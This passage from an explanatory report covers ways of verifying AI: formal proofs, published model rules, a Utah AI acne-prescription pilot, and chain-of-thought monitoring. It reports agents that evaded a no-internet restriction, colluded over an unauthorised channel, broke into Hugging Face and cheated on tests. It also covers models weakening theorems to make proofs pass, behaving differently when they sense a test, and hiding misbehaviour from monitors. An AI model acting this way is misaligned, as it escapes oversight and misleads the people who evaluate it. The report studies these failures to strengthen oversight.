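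Neither check shows that the source supports the claim. A chatbot could tell a tenant that the city repairs all boilers for free and correctly quote a clause that says so, while the next clause excludes damage caused by tenants. The search might also have found last year's lease. Citations make such mistakes much easier to find, since the tenant can open the lease and read on, but someone still has to check. Citations help least when the claim is that something is missing, such as "the lease contains no rule about pets", because no single passage can confirm it.

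### Machine-checked proofs

For mathematics and some software, a computer can check much more than an output's form. In a system such as Lean, a person or an LLM writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this is one of the best uses for LLMs, because if one hallucinates an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the LLM has to try again. People can trust a proof that passes without trusting the LLM or knowing whether it understood anything.

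However, a valid proof may prove the wrong theorem. For example, "some runner is at least as fast as every runner" differs from "for every runner, some runner is at least as fast". The second is true of any group, since each runner is as fast as herself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how the same swap of "some" and "every" can turn an important theorem, that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, into a trivial one. The trivial version looks almost right and is easy to prove, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

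*FaithformBench* (2026) gives an example that is harder to spot. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave an LLM the deliberately false claim that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 and asked for a formal version. The LLM added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss this example in *The proof is in the spec* and point out that an LLM rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. They cite a study in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant what the original mathematics meant. In another case, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method,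 which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

These problems are smaller when the property is simple and the proof is about the program itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash.

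The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them, but the proof covers them all. Arvan's argument from finite evidence therefore doesn't apply to the verified programs, although it may still apply to the model that wrote the proofs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but a program called Rocq checks them, so people only have to understand the specification and trust Rocq. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and Claude helped to fix them.

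The researchers worked with the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so a mistake in translating the source code could not invalidate their proof. The proof still relied on a correct description of the processor, in this case RISC-V, which has a relatively simple design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for a program on x86 processors, which are harder to describe formally but much more common.

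The guarantee for the 123 libraries is narrow, because a library that never crashes may still compute the wrong answer, and the proofs cover the test programs, which may not use every function in a library. Proving that a program always does what it should requires a complete specification of what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Experts took years to produce such a proof for about 8,700 lines of its code.

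A housing office could use this approach for part of its work. If an LLM writes the program that ranks repairs by points, the office could demand a proof that the program never ranks a repair below one with fewer points. It couldn't get a proof that its chatbot never misleads tenants, because whether a reply is misleading depends on what a tenant already believes and what she will do next, and nobody knows how to state that formally.

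### Published rules

Developers write rules in ordinary language for requirements that nobody can formalise. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and it means that models should serve what people value, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

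Publishing a rule gives people a standard for judging a model's behaviour, which many earlier disputes lacked. It doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. If a company has promised that its chatbot will be honest, for example, a user or journalist can point to that promise when the chatbot flatters someone and ask why it was broken. Without a published rule, the company could call the flattery friendliness. Testers can also turn rules into test cases and report how often a model departs from them.

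OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover. That may well produce better behaviour, but it makes the standard harder to apply. Two testers will probably agree on whether a reply followed a rule against opening with a compliment, but they may disagree about whether it showed care. A compromise would be to publish examples of replies that meet each value and replies that don't, so that outsiders can check whether they would judge new cases the same way.

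The company also writes the rules, trains the models and can change both. A city that buys a chatbot can write its own requirements into the contract in addition to the developer's, for example that the chatbot must never promise a free repair, and test whether the chatbot meets them.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah combines several of these methods. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

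Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. For a renewal, a prescriber has normally already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. With a new prescription, the AI could get both wrong, so it makes sense to start with a smaller list.

The list gives the firmest protection, as long as ordinary software enforces it. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, isn't on the list because it comes as a capsule, so the AI can never prescribe it, however badly it misjudges a patient. But the list can't ensure that the AI picks the right treatment from it, or that the patient has acne. A patient with rosacea, which can look similar, could get a permitted cream that irritates her skin.

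In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. This should catch treatments that conflict with something in the record, such as an allergy, but not an allergy the patient forgot to mention. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so the physician also can't tell on the day whether one will work. The stage covers only 100 patients, so it can easily miss rare errors. An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, while an error that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance. Even if the physician finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 3%.

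Another risk is that physicians will approve whatever looks reasonable. The pilot would give better evidence if physicians chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. Where the two differed, a second physician could judge which was better without knowing which came from the AI.

By the 500th patient, an error that affects one in 100 will almost certainly have appeared, but one that affects one in 1,000 still has a 61% chance of never having appeared. If the record is clean, the upper bound on the error rate falls to 0.6%. In this second stage, however, the review comes after the patient gets the prescription, so it can correct a mistake but not prevent it. This is acceptable mainly because the list excludes the most dangerous drugs. The later review could also reveal side effects and treatments that didn't work, but only if someone asks the patients how they are doing.

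The value of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, and an error that used to affect one in 100 patients starts to affect one in 20. The chance that a week's sample includes at least one such error rises from 18% to 64%, so the physician should notice the change within a few weeks. A rare but serious error could continue for years without appearing in the sample, and complaints from patients or pharmacists would probably reveal it first.

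If physicians review only prescriptions, none of the three stages will detect when the AI turns away a patient who needed treatment, so physicians would have to review refusals too. If the AI is updated, the results from the first 500 patients would be evidence about the previous version. The new version should go back to the first stage, even if it scores better on every benchmark.

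## Monitoring models in use

The physicians in the Utah pilot eventually check only a sample of what the AI prescribes. Software can watch a model much more closely. A monitor, usually a second LLM, reads a record of what the model is doing and alerts someone if something looks wrong. The record can include the model's outputs and actions (such as the messages it sends and the files it deletes), its chain of thought, and the activity inside its network.

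Developers have worked hard on monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Nine months later, the company reported that its newest model's chain of thought revealed a good deal less.

### Five conditions

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its chain of thought and actions. Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a chain of thought works only under five conditions, and they propose a developer disclosure for each.

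Chain-of-thought monitoring first requires a model to write out its reasoning and to need that writing for difficult work. If an agent can plan a complicated change to a database without writing anything down, a monitor can check only the change itself. Some research models already do much of their reasoning in internal states instead of text. Journalists have reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to have access to raw chains of thought and to the relevant details of a model's architecture.

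The text also has to be readable. One OpenAI agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary," which is terse but intelligible. When OpenAI published a case of misbehaviour in October 2026, it added "plain-language interpretations" of what its agents had written, presumably because readers would have found the original hard to follow. Davies and Bearman suggest having an LLM rate readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), after checking its ratings against people's.

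A model's chain of thought can be readable but still unfaithful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers. The chain of thought gave a seemingly independent rationale, so a monitor had trouble detecting the opinion's influence. Davies and Bearman recommend using several tests of faithfulness, because planting hints, altering steps and rewording the text can each reveal a different problem.

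A monitor can miss harmful behaviour even when the chain of thought is faithful. Suppose an agent uses another team's password and writes that the task requires it. A monitor that accepts this justification will not flag the behaviour. Davies and Bearman ask developers to report what share of harmful behaviour their monitors miss.

A monitor could catch everything by flagging every run, so it also matters how often it clears harmless ones. OpenAI uses a score that combines the two rates:

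score = (share of bad runs flagged) × (share of good runs cleared).

A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. But a monitor with a respectable score can still be unusable when bad runs are rare. If 100 runs in a million are bad, the first monitor will catch 80 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

Lastly, reading the chain of thought is useful only if it shows something the actions don't. Actions alone can show that an agent has wiped a server. But OpenAI points out that if a model does poorly at safety research, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or was holding back. Davies and Bearman want developers to compare monitors that see only actions, only the chain of thought, or both. The size of the gap in the monitors' performance is not enough by itself, because it can shrink either when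 monitors get better at judging actions or when the chain of thought becomes less informative, and only the second is a problem.

### Useful without being complete

During the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor could flag the agent on those words alone, even though they don't explain why it carried on. A chain of thought can therefore be useful to a monitor while leaving out much of what determined the model's behaviour. It can also reflect the model's reasoning but be of little use because the monitor can't judge it.

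Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, illustrate both with experiments. In the first, DeepSeek-14B, an open model, looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the model writing that it had identified a flaw. Removing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step was connected to the computation behind the verdict, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

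Three LLMs then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They were given the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and a reference answer. Even so, their majority verdict matched the human rating only 42% of the time, whereas rating every analysis as correct would have matched the human rating 53% of the time. Across the analyses of three models, the LLM judges identified only four of the 34 incorrect ones.

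In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that a program would reserve too little memory if its input contained a null character, which marks the end of a piece of text. The judges unanimously accepted this claim, but the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at that character, so the program reserves enough memory. A human expert who received the same materials rejected the claim, which suggests that the judges lacked skill rather than information. The judges were GPT-5.4, a smaller version of it, and GPT-4.1, so newer models might do better.

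The other experiment used factual questions with planted hints from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule based only on the final answers did just as well. The monitor's success was therefore not evidence that the chain of thought had helped or that it was faithful. Seven analyses of the network also failed to find a compact mechanism behind the changes.

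Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to state which property they tested and what material they used. This matters to a city that rents a chatbot, because many suppliers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought. The summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction, which a monitor could use to judge how far to trust an answer. A developer's results from the raw text may therefore not apply to the summary.

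### A monitor that was not running

Davies and Bearman do not address whether a monitor covers everything a model does. But a gap in coverage played a large part in what they call arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got online anyway, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A main cause was that agents were trying to cheat on their tests. Of the 898 tasks in the tests, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

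OpenAI already monitored the chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly some of the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitor during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the claim is made with hindsight.

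An earlier alarm would have helped only if the right people had acted on it. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those findings were. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have access to tools during training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

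### Less to read

The model mainly responsible for the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The decline appeared even in tests where nobody encouraged the model to avoid detection.

In those tests, a monitor read all or part of the record of a task and answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer. Monitors given only the chain of thought and monitors given the full record generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors given only the actions did better with Astra, partly because its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI does not count all of that gain as a real improvement. Reading the chain of thought still helped considerably.

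Much of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more often writes almost nothing. The gap between the two models narrows when their chains of thought are equally long. Operators could probably recover some of the loss by having Astra reason at greater length, which would take more time and computing power. But even at matched lengths, Astra remained harder to monitor on the questions involving patients' opinions.

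Astra also relies less on its chain of thought. With reasoning turned off, it can do many more tasks than earlier models, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer that setting to customers, but the same ability could let the model do more without writing about it in its chain of thought when reasoning is turned on.

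OpenAI released Astra because its other tests indicated that the model behaves better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on chains of thought, some of the drop could have come from Astra writing less in them. Tests of what the models did in simulated workplaces are better evidence, and Astra took fewer destructive actions in those too.

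OpenAI considers the model's good behaviour the main protection against harm and monitoring an additional layer, but it has extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. If later models decline as much again, it expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but does not specify the limit.

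Other developers describe similar changes. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind, as quoted by Davies and Bearman, calls the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but still finds its chain of thought legible and informative. The companies use different definitions and tests, so their results do not show whose models are easiest to monitor.

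### What outsiders can check

Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three had fully reported how much the chain of thought adds to monitoring actions. They had reported only partially on access and architecture, readability, faithfulness and detection, for example by reporting a single type of test or publishing results in a research paper instead of a system card. Davies and Bearman conclude that companies could feasibly report on all five conditions, since at least one company has reported on each. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because no company has reported fully on any of the last four.

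Most of the figures also come from the companies' own private tests. Companies sometimes give outsiders more access. For a report by the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. Davies and Bearman want a similar arrangement for routine disclosures, with evaluators working inside the companies or an independent organisation verifying the results. Either arrangement would also help courts and victims, who may need evidence that only the developer has.

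Davies and Bearman's scheme mostly measures symptoms. The best-documented cause of misleading chains of thought is training that penalises a model for what it writes there, which can teach it to stop mentioning misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave. They left this cause off their list because outsiders can't verify it and companies guard the details of their training. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's chain of thought, but outsiders can't check this.

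Disclosure may not stop the decline in monitorability, either. Davies and Bearman hope companies will protect monitorability if losing it damages their reputations. But OpenAI released Astra while openly acknowledging the problem, and Davies and Bearman accept that reputation alone may not be enough.

### Translating internal activity

If models write less, monitors can look at the activity inside the network. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, so people need some way to translate it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to translate it into words. One copy writes a description of a list of numbers, and the other tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close to the original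 as possible.

Leaving something important out of a description makes h harder to reconstruct, so the descriptions should become more informative as training continues, and the researchers found that they did. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could therefore be fluent but wrong, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not written this in its output.

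Another tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out concepts that a network represents partway through its computation. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it should ideally pick out "Texas". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from a version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably, mainly by discarding noisy data.

Anthropic also used tools for reading internal activity when it audited Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored each test conversation from 1 to 10 for whether Mythos had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the conversations scored 6 or higher, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.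 If it behaves better when it detects a test, the audit will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly for a full account of how they work. Lindsey writes that it now prioritises research that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may become less revealing. Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
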